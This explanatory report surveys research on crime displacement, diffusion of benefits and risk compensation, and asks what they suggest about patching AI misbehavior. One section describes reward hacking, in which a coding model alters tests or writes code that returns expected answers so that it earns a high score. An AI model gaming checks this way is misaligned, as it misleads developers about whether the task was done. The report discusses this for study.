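# Displacement and risk compensation after safety measures, and what they suggest about patching AI misbehavior

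## What do displacement and risk compensation mean?

Displacement and risk compensation are two ways people's reactions can reduce the benefit of a safety measure. In displacement, the harm moves. For example, when the residents of one street fit better locks, a burglar breaks into houses on the next street instead. In risk compensation, people who have become safer take more risks, as when a driver goes faster after getting better brakes. Criminologists have studied displacement since the 1970s, mainly to learn whether preventing crime in one place only moves it to another. Most research on risk compensation concerns road safety, and some concerns sport and infectious disease. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem when they correct a misbehavior in one of their systems, because the correction may also change other behavior.

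### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement is a change in the place, time, target, method, type or perpetrator of a harm, caused by a measure against it. In the encyclopedia entry *Displacement*, Andresen (2010) traces the list to Thomas Reppetto, who named five of the six forms in 1976. Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added the sixth, a change of perpetrator.

The burglar's move to the next street is a change of place, the form that researchers look for most often. *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994), a review of 55 studies, includes an example of a change of time. After a campaign in the English city of Plymouth urged drivers to lock their cars, some car crime seems to have shifted to the early hours of the morning. In a change of target, the offender can stay in the same neighborhood but choose a different victim. If half the houses display burglar-alarm signs, the other half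 become the obvious choice. After London post offices put screens between cashiers and customers, some robbers changed their method. Most of them threatened the staff with firearms at the screen, and they tended to fail. A car thief who takes up armed robbery has changed the type of offense. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, gives an example of a change of perpetrator from the port of Rotterdam, where employees became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port tightened its security. They helped smugglers past the checks or supplied them with information and access cards.

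Researchers define some of these categories differently. Hamilton-Smith, in *Anticipated Consequences*, a study of how to measure displacement, counts a change of target only when the offender picks a different type of target, so a burglar who tries the house next door has changed only place. Andresen counts this as a change of target. Researchers disagree more sharply about perpetrators. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police, classes the arrival of new offenders as replacement and reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make to carry on offending. That distinction is fair for describing offenders, but the wider list of six is more useful for counting harm, because new dealers can keep a drug market going after the old ones are arrested.

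The forms can also combine. In Hesseling's example, a burglar moves to another neighborhood, adopts new tactics and works at a different time of day. This variety makes displacement hard to detect. If some burglars turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing, each increase may be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in crime figures. It is just as easy to see displacement where there is none. Burglary may rise in the next street because the neighborhood has changed or because burglary is rising everywhere. Neither is displacement, because the definition requires the preventive measure to have caused the change.

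Displacement does not have to cancel out a measure's benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing imagines a project that prevents 100 crimes in its own area and pushes 50 into a neighboring one, for a net reduction of 50. The displaced crimes may also be less serious, or fall on people better able to bear them, which Barr and Pease called benign displacement. Malign displacement leaves matters worse than before, for example when thieves turn to violence. Prevention would be pointless only under "total displacement", in which offenders get around every obstacle and crime does not fall at all. How often anything close to that happens is an empirical question.

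A safety measure sometimes reduces harm at places, times or targets it did not cover. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). Earlier researchers had described it under other names, including "halo effect" and "free rider effect". Clarke and Weisburd's clearest example is a fleet of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet. The local children had learned that a camera could identify them, but they did not know which buses had one.

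Clarke and Weisburd used the term a little more narrowly than that short definition suggests, keeping "diffusion" for reductions that the measure's direct action cannot readily explain, such as those on the 75 buses without cameras. When the authorities closed a red-light district in North London, burglary and car theft fell there too, probably because the people committing those crimes no longer had a reason to visit. Clarke and Weisburd counted this as an ordinary side effect because the causal link is direct and easy to follow.

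### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means that people who have been made safer behave in riskier ways, which cancels part or all of the safety gain. Gibson and Crooks (1938), in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, argued that better brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer". They held that a driver keeps a fixed ratio between the clear road ahead and the distance needed to stop. For example, a driver who needs 40 meters to stop might keep 60 meters clear. If new brakes cut the stopping distance to 30 meters, the driver gets used to them and soon feels that 45 meters is enough. The clear road is still 1.5 times the stopping distance, but the margin has shrunk from 20 meters to 15.

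People can only respond to protection that they notice. In the definition given in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a literature review by Vrolix (2006), road users compensate for changes that they perceive as making them safer. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage faster driving, with a shatterproof windshield, which does not.

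Behavioral adaptation is the broadest of several related terms, and covers every change in behavior that a safety measure triggers, including changes for the better. Moral hazard is the insurers' term for carelessness that insurance encourages. The Peltzman effect is another name for risk compensation, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had not lowered the highway death rate. In his model, drivers accept a higher chance of dying in exchange for speed, thrills and recklessness. A safety device reduces that added risk, so they drive faster and more recklessly. This response is rational, but his model doesn't specify how large it will be.

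Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim. According to the psychologist Gerald Wilde, people keep comparing the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept and adjust their behavior until the two match, as a thermostat holds a room at its set temperature. If he is right, a safety measure brings no lasting gain unless it also lowers the risk people are willing to accept.

A person can accept that risk compensation happens without accepting Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which is one proposed explanation for it. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*. In Paris during the Covid-19 pandemic, their testers asked pedestrians for directions from one meter away, sometimes wearing a mask and sometimes not. Pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimeters closer to a masked tester. In a virtual-reality experiment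 with 64 participants, the distance shrank by 12 to 18 percent, and it shrank most among those who thought the mask lowered their risk most. The researchers then modeled contagion under deliberately unfavorable assumptions, with a mask that only halves the risk and a person who moves 15 centimeters closer in response. Even then, the shorter distance never canceled the mask's protection. The compensation was far from the near-complete cancellation that Vrolix takes Wilde's theory to predict, although Wilde was concerned with risk as people perceive it, and over a longer time than one conversation.

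Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, objected to the term "risk compensation" because it builds an explanation into the name of the phenomenon. He preferred "human behavior feedback", which also covers people who become more careful. His objection is good, but the older term remains in common use.

### How much of the gain is lost

What policymakers want to know is how large the effect is. The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that changed behavior undoes. Vrolix opens with the case of an airbag that would cut the risk of injury in a crash by 25 percent if everyone drove exactly as before. Suppose that injuries in fact fall by only 15 percent, and that changed driving accounts for the whole shortfall. Then:

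offset = (25 − 15) / 25 = 40 percent

This is a partial offset, and the airbag is still worth having. If injuries did not fall at all, the offset would be full, at 100 percent. If they rose, the offset would exceed 100 percent and the measure would have backfired. With an airbag that removes a quarter of the risk in each crash, drivers would have to crash about 13 percent more often to produce the 40 percent offset, and a third more often to produce a full one.

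In Evans's formula for the same idea, the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the expected change, where f represents the reaction of road users. An offset of 40 percent corresponds to f = −0.4. A positive f means people became more careful and the measure improved safety more than its engineers expected.

An experiment by Evans and Herman shows a partial offset. Drivers waited at a junction on a private road and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters gave the waiting car more acceleration, it would have added half a second to the drivers' safety margin, but the drivers accepted tighter gaps and lost 0.37 seconds of that gain, an offset of 74 percent. Evans also cites a measure that backfired. In a study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings, cars struck about twice as many people on the painted ones, relative to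 the number who used them. If the paint made the difference, perhaps by giving pedestrians a false sense of security, the offset was well above 100 percent.

The answer also depends on whose safety one counts. Peltzman believed that seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features had shifted part of the danger from drivers to pedestrians. A calculation that covered only the people inside the car would have missed any such shift.

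### Blocked offenders and protected people

Displacement and risk compensation both make a safety measure less effective than its designers hoped, but they involve different people with different aims. In displacement, a measure obstructs someone who is trying to do the harmful thing, and that person looks for another way to do it. In risk compensation, nobody intends the harm. For example, a driver wants to arrive sooner, and better brakes let her drive faster at a risk she finds acceptable.

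A burglar alarm can cause both displacement and risk compensation. The burglar tries the house next door, and the owner, now feeling secure, stops locking the back door. A researcher has to count burglaries at houses without alarms to detect the displacement, and observe the owner to detect the risk compensation. Installing alarms along the whole street might stop the burglar but would not get the owner to lock the back door again. Knowing that burglars seldom move on to other targets also does not help much in predicting whether drivers will respond to a safety measure by speeding up.

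### What a patch to an AI system is

A patch is a small correction to a program. In conventional software, an engineer can often find the faulty lines and rewrite them. Most of the behavior of the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants cannot be traced to such lines, because it depends on an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training. In this report, a patch to an AI system means a change to its training, filters or working environment that is meant to correct one observed misbehavior.

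Much of the training works by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want. For example, if they score a coding model by whether its programs pass a set of tests, the model may get full marks by altering the tests or by writing a program that just returns the expected answers. Reward hacking means earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task well.

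Developers who discover the altered tests can give a low score to any attempt that edits a test file, or lock the files so that the model cannot change them. They can also add safeguards around the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring of its actions, and limits on what it can access. Many safeguards are meant to prevent human misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with malicious software.

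How far a change in training reaches depends on generalization, the spread of a trained behavior, good or bad, to situations that were not in the training. A model that gets low scores for altering tests might learn to leave all scoring machinery alone, including parts that nobody thought to check, which would look like diffusion of benefits. It might instead learn to leave the test files alone but write code that just returns the expected answers, which would look like a change of method. The developers might also change their behavior. Once they no longer see altered tests, they might rely on the model more and read its code less closely.

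## Does crime move elsewhere when one place or target is protected?

Most crime does not move elsewhere when one place or target is protected. Reviewers of well over a hundred evaluations of locks, cameras, street closures and police patrols found no sign in most comparisons that crime had moved to the surrounding streets. Where some crime had moved, the amount was usually smaller than the fall in the protected area. Crime nearby has dropped at least as often as it has risen. The best evidence of displacement comes from a very large experiment in Bogotá, where extra policing seems to have pushed some property crime into neighboring streets. Nearly all of this research concerns movement over short distances, and researchers know much less about offenders who change their methods, their hours or the kind of crime they commit.

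### How researchers measure displacement

To detect whether crime has moved nearby, a researcher needs crime counts from three areas, before and after the measure begins. The treated area gets the measure. The buffer area is the untreated area around it, where displaced crime would most likely appear. The control area resembles the treated area but is too far away for the measure to affect it, so its crime counts indicate what would have happened without the measure.

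In 2003 the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined these counts in the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It is the change in the buffer area divided by the change in the treated area, each measured relative to the control area:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the treated, buffer and control areas, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the measure.

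Suppose a town pays for better locks in one neighborhood. Burglaries there fall from 200 a year to 140. In the streets around it they rise from 100 to 115, and in a control area across town they stay at 1,000. Then:

WDQ = (0.115 − 0.100) / (0.140 − 0.200) = 0.015 / −0.060 = −0.25

The locks prevented 60 burglaries in the treated neighborhood, but a quarter of that gain was displaced. The area next door had 15 more burglaries, so the town had 45 fewer overall. A WDQ of −1 would mean total displacement, and anything below −1 would mean that the locks had increased burglaries overall. A positive WDQ points to diffusion of benefits. For example, if burglaries in the buffer area had fallen from 100 to 85, the WDQ would be +0.25.

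The control area can change the result a great deal. Suppose burglary was falling across the whole town, and the control area went from 1,000 burglaries to 900. Without the new locks, the treated neighborhood would have had about 180 burglaries and the buffer area about 90. The locks then prevented only about 40 burglaries, while the buffer area had about 25 more than expected. Changing only the control area's figures in this way gives a WDQ of −0.625. Without a control area, a researcher would have estimated displacement at a quarter of the gain, when it was closer to two thirds.

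The quotient is also meaningless unless the measure worked. If burglary rises in the treated area, the denominator changes sign, so a rise in the buffer area produces a positive WDQ, which would normally indicate that benefits had spread. Researchers therefore first check that burglary fell in the treated area.

### What the reviews found

John Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993 and found substantial displacement in only three. In Hesseling's review a year later, 40 percent of the studies reported no displacement. Both men often had to rely on evaluators' own conclusions about whether crime had moved, because few evaluators had published the counts.

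*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is a more systematic review. It covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the surroundings so that a crime becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with locks, cameras or street closures. Many evaluations reported on several areas or types of crime, so together they yielded 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations, diffusion of benefits in 27 percent, and neither in nearly half. These percentages count small and large shifts equally, so they don't show whether a measure was worthwhile on balance. Only 13 of the evaluations contained enough data to judge that. In those 13, displacement tended to be smaller than the fall in crime in the treated area, and diffusion was somewhat more likely than displacement.

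*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covers 44 studies of concentrated policing, including patrols, crackdowns and problem-oriented policing, in which officers analyze a specific local problem and design a response to it. Evaluators reported some displacement of crime to other places in 39 percent of the studies and none in 55 percent.

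Sixteen of the 44 studies had before-and-after counts for treated, buffer and control areas, and Bowers and colleagues combined them statistically. Because some studies offered a choice of results, the team ran the calculation once with the results most favorable to the police and once with the least favorable. Crime was 13 to 28 percent lower in the treated areas than if it had followed the trend in the control areas, and 4 to 12 percent lower in the buffer areas. The unfavorable estimate for the buffer areas is too uncertain to count as evidence of diffusion, since its confidence interval runs from about 5 percent more crime to about 12 percent less. When the team sampled a thousand combinations of results between the two extremes, the average fall in the buffer areas was again not statistically significant.

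Five of the 16 studies were randomized trials, in which chance decides which areas get the extra policing, so it is much safer to credit the police with any change. Crime in the buffer areas of these trials fell by about 13 percent, just enough to be statistically significant. Bowers and colleagues also calculated the WDQ for the 16 studies, and where crime in the buffer areas had changed, it indicated diffusion more often than displacement. Nearly all the studies had been published, so others with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. A standard correction for missing studies reduced the estimates somewhat but did not change the conclusions.

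An offender driven out of a few blocks might travel further than the researchers looked. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), Telep and colleagues partly addressed this problem by reviewing measures that covered areas larger than crime hot spots, which are small places with a great deal of crime. They found 43 studies, none of them randomized, and could combine the results of 20. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

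*Crime place policy and politics* (2024) brought together 17 systematic reviews of place-based measures and concluded that these measures do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Reviews in this field often include the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 17 independent reviews would be.

CREST gives a higher figure for displacement than Guerette and Bowers, but the two are compatible because they count different things. In a search of research published up to March 2021, CREST found 69 studies that had tested for displacement, and 38 of them, or 55 percent, showed some. It counted a whole study if it contained any sign of displacement in any form, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each observation separately.

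CREST also found that 30 of the 33 studies that tested for diffusion had detected it, and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is unfair because researchers routinely look for displacement, which critics demand, but may test for diffusion only after noticing a drop in crime nearby. Bowers and colleagues found the same imbalance in the 44 policing studies they reviewed. Evaluators reported diffusion in 43 percent and its absence in just 5 percent, and had not examined it in most of the others. The reviews are good evidence that total displacement is not the normal result, but weaker evidence that crime also falls in the surrounding streets.

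### Jersey City

Most evaluators ask first whether a measure worked and treat displacement as a side issue. David Weisburd and his colleagues made displacement the main question in their Jersey City, New Jersey, study, *Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006). *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) presents the results again, along with what offenders told the researchers.

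The researchers chose places where displacement should have been easy to detect. No physical barrier enclosed them, and the surrounding blocks had enough crime for a fall to be visible but not so much that a rise would go unnoticed. The researchers also looked for offenders who needed the money and would feel pressure to carry on somewhere. They had intended to include a burglary site, but dropped it because the police did not carry out the plan consistently, which left two sites.

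On Cornelison Avenue, a center of street prostitution, the police assigned two full-time officers, arrested many clients in seven undercover operations and had a troublesome patch of woodland fenced off. They also worked with local groups that offered the women social services and drug treatment. Storms Avenue was a violent drug market. A nine-officer narcotics team took over the area, which previously had two officers. Prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders, and officials used building regulations to pressure landlords and shopkeepers.

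The team marked out two buffer areas around each site, one right next to it and one further away. Neither got extra policing. The officers carried maps and had to justify any arrest they made outside the target area. Twelve trained observers watched individual blocks for 20 minutes at a time before, during and after the operations, and completed more than 6,000 sessions.

In the first month, observed prostitution on Cornelison Avenue dropped by almost 70 percent, from about three incidents per session to one. It also dropped in both buffer areas, by 38 to 64 percent after adjustment for citywide trends, and most of these drops were statistically significant. On Storms Avenue, drug activity fell by 55 percent in the first month. It fell by 33 to 80 percent in the buffer areas there, but from such a low starting level that chance could explain the change. The results were clearer for public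 disorder, such as loud disputes and street drinking, which fell by 43 to 64 percent in the buffer areas, about as much as on Storms Avenue itself.

These effects are large, but the study had no control area. The researchers could not find a comparable part of Jersey City, and more observers would have been expensive. Instead, they adjusted for citywide trends in emergency calls. A local decline with some other cause could therefore have been mistaken for diffusion.

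The team also interviewed 47 people arrested at the prostitution site and 51 arrested at the drug site. Only three prostitutes and six of the drug arrestees said they had moved elsewhere. The true number may be higher, because people who left the area early were less likely to be arrested there and interviewed. An ethnographer who spent time in and around the prostitution site, and did not depend on arrests, also found that offenders resisted moving.

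The offenders did change their methods. Some of the women began to arrange meetings with clients in advance so that they no longer had to wait on the street. Several worked very late at night or very early in the morning to avoid patrols. One tried selling drugs, but used them herself and fell out with her supplier. Observers on the sidewalk would have missed the prearranged meetings, so the 70 percent fall must include some prostitution that had only moved indoors. Weisburd and colleagues consider even this a benefit, since there is less crime on the street and probably less in total. The residents of Cornelison Avenue would presumably agree, but the women were not necessarily any safer.

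### Why offenders stay and why benefits spread

The criminologist Nick Tilley argues that security can reduce crime, not just move it. He asks whether crime would rise if everyone removed all their locks, alarms and guards. Almost anyone would say yes, in which case adding security must be able to reduce crime. Tilley is answering the extreme version of the view that crime moves elsewhere when a target is protected. People who expect this usually assume that an offender's upbringing, poverty or character compels him to steal, so a locked door will only send him to the next one.

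Offenders may instead weigh effort and risk against reward, however roughly, and often decide that the next-best opportunity isn't worth the trouble. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the early 1980s, only 43 percent said they would look for another target if something prevented them from committing an offense. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

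Moving is hard for offenders partly because they don't know the new territory. Most of the offenders in Jersey City lived close to where they worked and relied on people they knew there. "I will always go into an area I know," one prostitute explained, because she could find help there if she needed it. Drug sellers faced greater danger because other dealers already controlled the obvious alternatives. One arrestee said of selling on another group's turf, "That's how people get themselves killed." In 1993, Eck had proposed a similar general rule, called familiarity decay, which holds that offenders are less likely to choose a target the further it is from the places they visit in daily life.

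Offenders may also find no suitable target nearby. Crime is heavily concentrated on certain streets, and the next street may lack whatever made the first one attractive. A check-cashing office draws robbers because its customers carry cash, and a robber who moves two blocks away leaves those customers behind. Other offenses have no lasting motive. A man about to throw a punch outside a crowded bar was not planning to hit someone that night, and if a police officer's presence calms him down, he has no reason to look for a fight elsewhere.

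Clarke and Weisburd offered two explanations for the spread of benefits. Offenders may be deterred because they overestimate how far a measure reaches, or discouraged because the remaining targets take too much effort for what they yield. In Jersey City, offenders did not know where the police operation ended or how long it would last. Someone who saw a narcotics team on one block could reasonably assume there was another on the next, much as children in the north of England had to assume that any bus might have a working camera. This kind of benefit depends on offenders staying uncertain. CREST reports that shifts in the timing of crime typically appeared when offenders thought a patrol scheme was temporary.

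Another explanation is that some of the offenders were in jail. A dealer who is locked up stops selling in the buffer area as well as on Storms Avenue, and Weisburd and colleagues think this accounts for part of the fall. It hardly counts as diffusion under Clarke and Weisburd's narrower definition. Bowers and colleagues could not rule out the same explanation for their policing studies. They think it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because locks and street closures put few people in jail, yet evaluations of these measures show a similar pattern.

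### Bogotá

In 2016 the city of Bogotá decided to concentrate its police and municipal services on streets with moderate to high crime, and agreed to choose the streets at random. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, and many of the detailed figures used here come from a 2019 draft of it. The experiment covered 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. Police nearly doubled their patrol time on 756 segments, from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city targeted 201 segments for services such as better lighting and clean-up, and 75 were in both groups. The rest received neither. The city hired no extra officers, but each patrol covered about 130 segments and gave extra time to only two, so the others lost little patrol time. The program ran for eight months.

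Displacement can bias an experiment like this. If thieves leave a patrolled street for a control street around the corner, crime rises on the control street, and the patrols look more effective than they were. To account for this, the researchers looked for displaced crime on untreated streets within 250 meters of a treated street and between 250 and 500 meters away, and used unaffected streets for comparison. They also followed 77,848 street segments outside the experiment but within 250 meters of it. They used a survey of about 24,000 residents to check that the extra patrols had not simply changed how often people reported crimes.

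The direct effects were small. The best estimate is that patrols and services together prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets in eight months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reported crime fell by 57 percent on the small group of streets that received both measures, but that result did not hold up with other estimation methods. Across the whole city, the best estimate is that the program increased reported crime by about 800 incidents, or 2 percent, though the 90 percent confidence interval includes zero.

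Across the treated streets and those nearby, Blattman and colleagues estimate 990 more property crimes over the eight months and 177 fewer violent crimes, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. The fall in violent crime is not statistically significant, and neither is the total increase in crime, which comes mostly from property crime. The difference between the property and violent crime estimates is significant, so the contrast is better supported than either number alone. It also fits the explanation the researchers favor, that a thief who avoids a patrolled street still wants money and can look for it on the next one, while violence that arises in a moment of anger may never happen if something interrupts it.

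The size of the displacement is much less certain. If the program prevented 100 crimes on treated streets and the city still ended up with 800 more, about 900 must have been added nearby. It is hard to see how preventing 100 crimes could displace 900, so much of that figure is probably noise. The upper limit on the program's success is firmer. According to Blattman and colleagues, the results rule out a reduction in total crime of more than 2 percent. But 2 percent of Bogotá's reported crime is about 800 incidents, eight times the estimated direct effect, so the experiment does not exclude a substantial diffusion of benefits.

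The findings from Bogotá and Jersey City can both be right. An extra 77 minutes of patrol a day is a much weaker measure than a full-time narcotics team, and a measure that prevents little crime leaves little crime to move elsewhere and little benefit to spread. But a trial of intensive policing in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, also found small direct effects and no evidence that benefits had spread. Someone planning a citywide program should give these two large Colombian trials more weight than the average of many small ones, particularly if the aim is to reduce theft.

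### What the measurements miss

A buffer area only captures crime that moves into it. Some evaluators of hot spots policing looked no more than one or two blocks away. Wim Bernasco found that people released from prison were more likely to offend near their current and former homes. A buffer around the treated streets would miss an offender who returned to an old neighborhood across town. Enlarging the buffer doesn't solve the problem, because the same number of displaced crimes is harder to detect in a larger total. Fifteen extra burglaries are a 15 percent rise in an area that had 100, but a 1.5 percent rise in one that had 1,000. Most researchers also draw the buffer as an even ring, although offenders may move mostly in one direction, such as along a bus route.

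Other kinds of displacement are harder still to detect, and few researchers look for them. In the evaluations that Guerette and Bowers collected, only 5 percent of the observations tested for a change of time, and 36 percent of those tests found one. Fourteen percent tested for a change of target, and 33 percent of those tests found one. Only 23 percent of the tests for a move to another place found one. The rates for time and target may be inflated, because evaluators are more likely to test for a change that already seems to be happening, but they are a reason not to assume that the findings on place apply to displacement in general. Counting only one type of crime can also make a scheme look more successful than it was. CREST describes a scheme in which residents marked their property so that the police could identify it if it was stolen. Burglaries of homes fell, but burglaries of commercial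 premises increased.

Offenders may take time to adapt, and a short study can end before they do. Bowers, Johnson and Alex Hirschfield examined a program that blocked access to the backs of houses. Burglars gradually began to enter through the front or by other routes. Burglary in the area still fell substantially, so the change of method undid only part of the gain. Benefits can also fade over time as people discover what a measure does not cover. Most evaluators compare one period before a measure with one period after it, and this cannot show whether an effect is lasting or already wearing off.

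The most general weakness is low statistical power, meaning that a study has too few crimes or places to detect a real effect. In the invented example, burglaries in the buffer area rose from 100 to 115. Even if burglaries happened independently, chance alone could produce a rise of that size. The underlying change might be anything from a fall of about 14 to a rise of about 44. If we take the fall of 60 in the treated area as exact, the WDQ could be anywhere from +0.23 to −0.73. Real crimes come in clusters, so the uncertainty is greater. Bowers and colleagues doubled their standard errors to allow for this, and the same adjustment would widen the range in the example to include total displacement.

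Pooling many studies helps, but percentages can hide how much is still uncertain. Under the unfavorable estimate in the policing review, crime could have risen by up to 5 percent in the buffer areas, compared with an average fall of 13 percent in the treated areas. If a treated area had 200 crimes and its buffer area had 1,000, a 13 percent fall would prevent 26 crimes in the treated area, while a 5 percent rise would add 50 in the buffer area. The typical study of hot spots policing has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and Blattman and colleagues judge that the combined evidence from those studies almost certainly still cannot rule out large harmful spillovers.

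## When does protection move harm, and when does it prevent it?

Protection is most likely to move harm when the people it blocks still want the same thing and can easily get it another way. When the painkiller OxyContin was reformulated to make it harder to misuse, many users switched to heroin, and about as many people died as before. But when household gas in Britain stopped being poisonous, total suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third. Research on car theft adds three conditions: whether thieves can see which cars have protection, how many cars have it, and whether thieves know where it ends. An average rate of displacement, like those in the reviews of policing and locks, combines cases that differ on all five conditions.

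### Hidden and visible car trackers

Lojack is a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on remotely, and trackers follow the signal to the car. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has Lojack, so a thief in an American city is as likely to pick a car with it as one without it. If car theft falls after Lojack arrives, every owner benefits, including those who never bought the device.

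In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that the presence of Lojack, a hidden tracking device for cars, was associated with a sharp drop in car theft in central cities and a smaller drop in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed. Lojack was introduced in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles after Lojack's introduction. About 2 percent of cars carried the device, and Ayres and Levitt estimate that the people who paid for it received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

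The figures for the three cities are raw declines, so they include the effects of anything else that reduced car theft there. Thieves' uncertainty may not explain the whole effect, because a tracker can also lead the police to the workshop that breaks up stolen cars, and closing it protects cars without trackers too.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had Lojack. Ford had an exclusive deal to install it free in new cars of certain models sold in four states, which included the country's two largest metropolitan areas. Dealers advertised the models in the local media. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004, broken down by state, model and year of sale, to compare thefts of each group of cars before and after the program began.

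Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, from 247 a year to 128. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52 percent, or about 22 cars a year, which offset 18 percent of the reduction. The increase was concentrated in states whose capitals were within 320 kilometers of a Lojack state's capital, where the theft risk for these models rose by 156 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the displacement to thieves supplying a market in spare parts. A buyer who needs a door for a particular Ford can't use one from another make, but can use one from the same model stolen in any state.

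The 18 percent figure is less certain than it looks. In a 2008 draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighboring states replaced most of the thefts that Lojack prevented. The published figure also counts only thefts displaced to other states. For other models in the four Lojack states, the best estimate is 298 fewer thefts a year, but the margin of error runs from about 760 fewer to 165 more. Lojack prevented only 119 thefts of protected cars, so the data can't rule out that all of those thefts shifted to other models, or that Lojack substantially reduced thefts of other models too. The main analysis also leaves out older cars of the protected models in the same states. Those cars had no tracker and shared many parts with the protected cars, so they may have been the closest substitutes for thieves.

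The contrast between the two countries still supports the idea that visible protection moves more crime than hidden protection. The same device reduced theft for all cars in one country but increased it for some unprotected cars in the other. But the countries also differed in ways other than visibility. The Mexican program ended at state borders that thieves could cross, and professional theft for parts may have been more common in Mexico.

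### Steering locks on some cars or all cars

A steering lock stops a thief from driving a car away without the key. British manufacturers agreed to fit one to every new car from January 1971, but did not add them to older cars. By the middle of 1962, West Germany already required an anti-theft device on all cars, new and old, and on all but the slowest motorcycles.

Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues (1976), in *Crime As Opportunity*, studied the British locks for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. They sampled about 40 stolen or illegally borrowed cars from each of London's 23 main divisional police stations in 1969 and again in 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9 percent of the first sample and 5.1 percent of the second, although their share of the cars on the road had grown slightly. A smaller sample of vans, trucks and motorcycles, which were not required to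 have the locks, showed no such change. The locks evidently protected new cars, whose risk of being taken fell by about two thirds, but the risk to older cars nearly doubled.

Mayhew and colleagues thought that some thieves had switched to older cars. This is plausible, but their London samples cannot show how many did, because they fit full switching and no switching equally well. Taken together, the two changes in risk imply that theft per car on the road rose by about half between 1969 and 1973. If every thief the locks stopped took an older car instead, the locks prevented no thefts, and the rate would have risen by about 50 percent without them. If no thief switched, the rate would have risen by nearly 90 percent without the locks, so they prevented many thefts.

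Mayhew and colleagues concluded that protecting only part of a class of property brings limited benefit, but they cited West Germany as a success. Car theft there had apparently fallen by 62 percent between 1960 and 1963. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, reports that this figure came from a counting error, because the German police statistics included motorcycles in 1960 but not in 1963. Thefts of all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, had fallen by 20 percent. No separate figures for cars exist before 1963, so the immediate effect on cars is unknown.

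In West Germany, thefts per registered car kept falling through the 1970s, but thefts of property from inside cars grew rapidly, and thefts of mopeds and motorcycles rose sharply. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles accounted for 70 percent of all vehicle thefts, and the total had doubled since before the law. The slowest mopeds were exempt, and a lock does less to protect a machine that a thief can wheel away or lift. Webb interprets the pattern as displacement from cars to mopeds. That may be right, but the rise took almost two decades and could have had other causes.

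In Britain, the rate of vehicle theft leveled off after 1980 as cars with steering locks replaced those without. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later review of vehicle security, also credits the locks with curbing the rise in theft. Over the same decade, the rate of theft from vehicles doubled. Webb mentions displacement as one possible reason, along with more valuable car stereos and a greater readiness to report thefts to the police.

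### OxyContin, heroin and payment cards

Users of the prescription opioid OxyContin could crush the original pills and take the whole dose at once. In August 2010, the manufacturer replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. People who depended on the drug still wanted an opioid, and heroin was a cheap alternative.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the reformulation. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the new pills drove people to heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Deaths climbed faster in areas where heroin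 and opioids had been easier to get before the reformulation.

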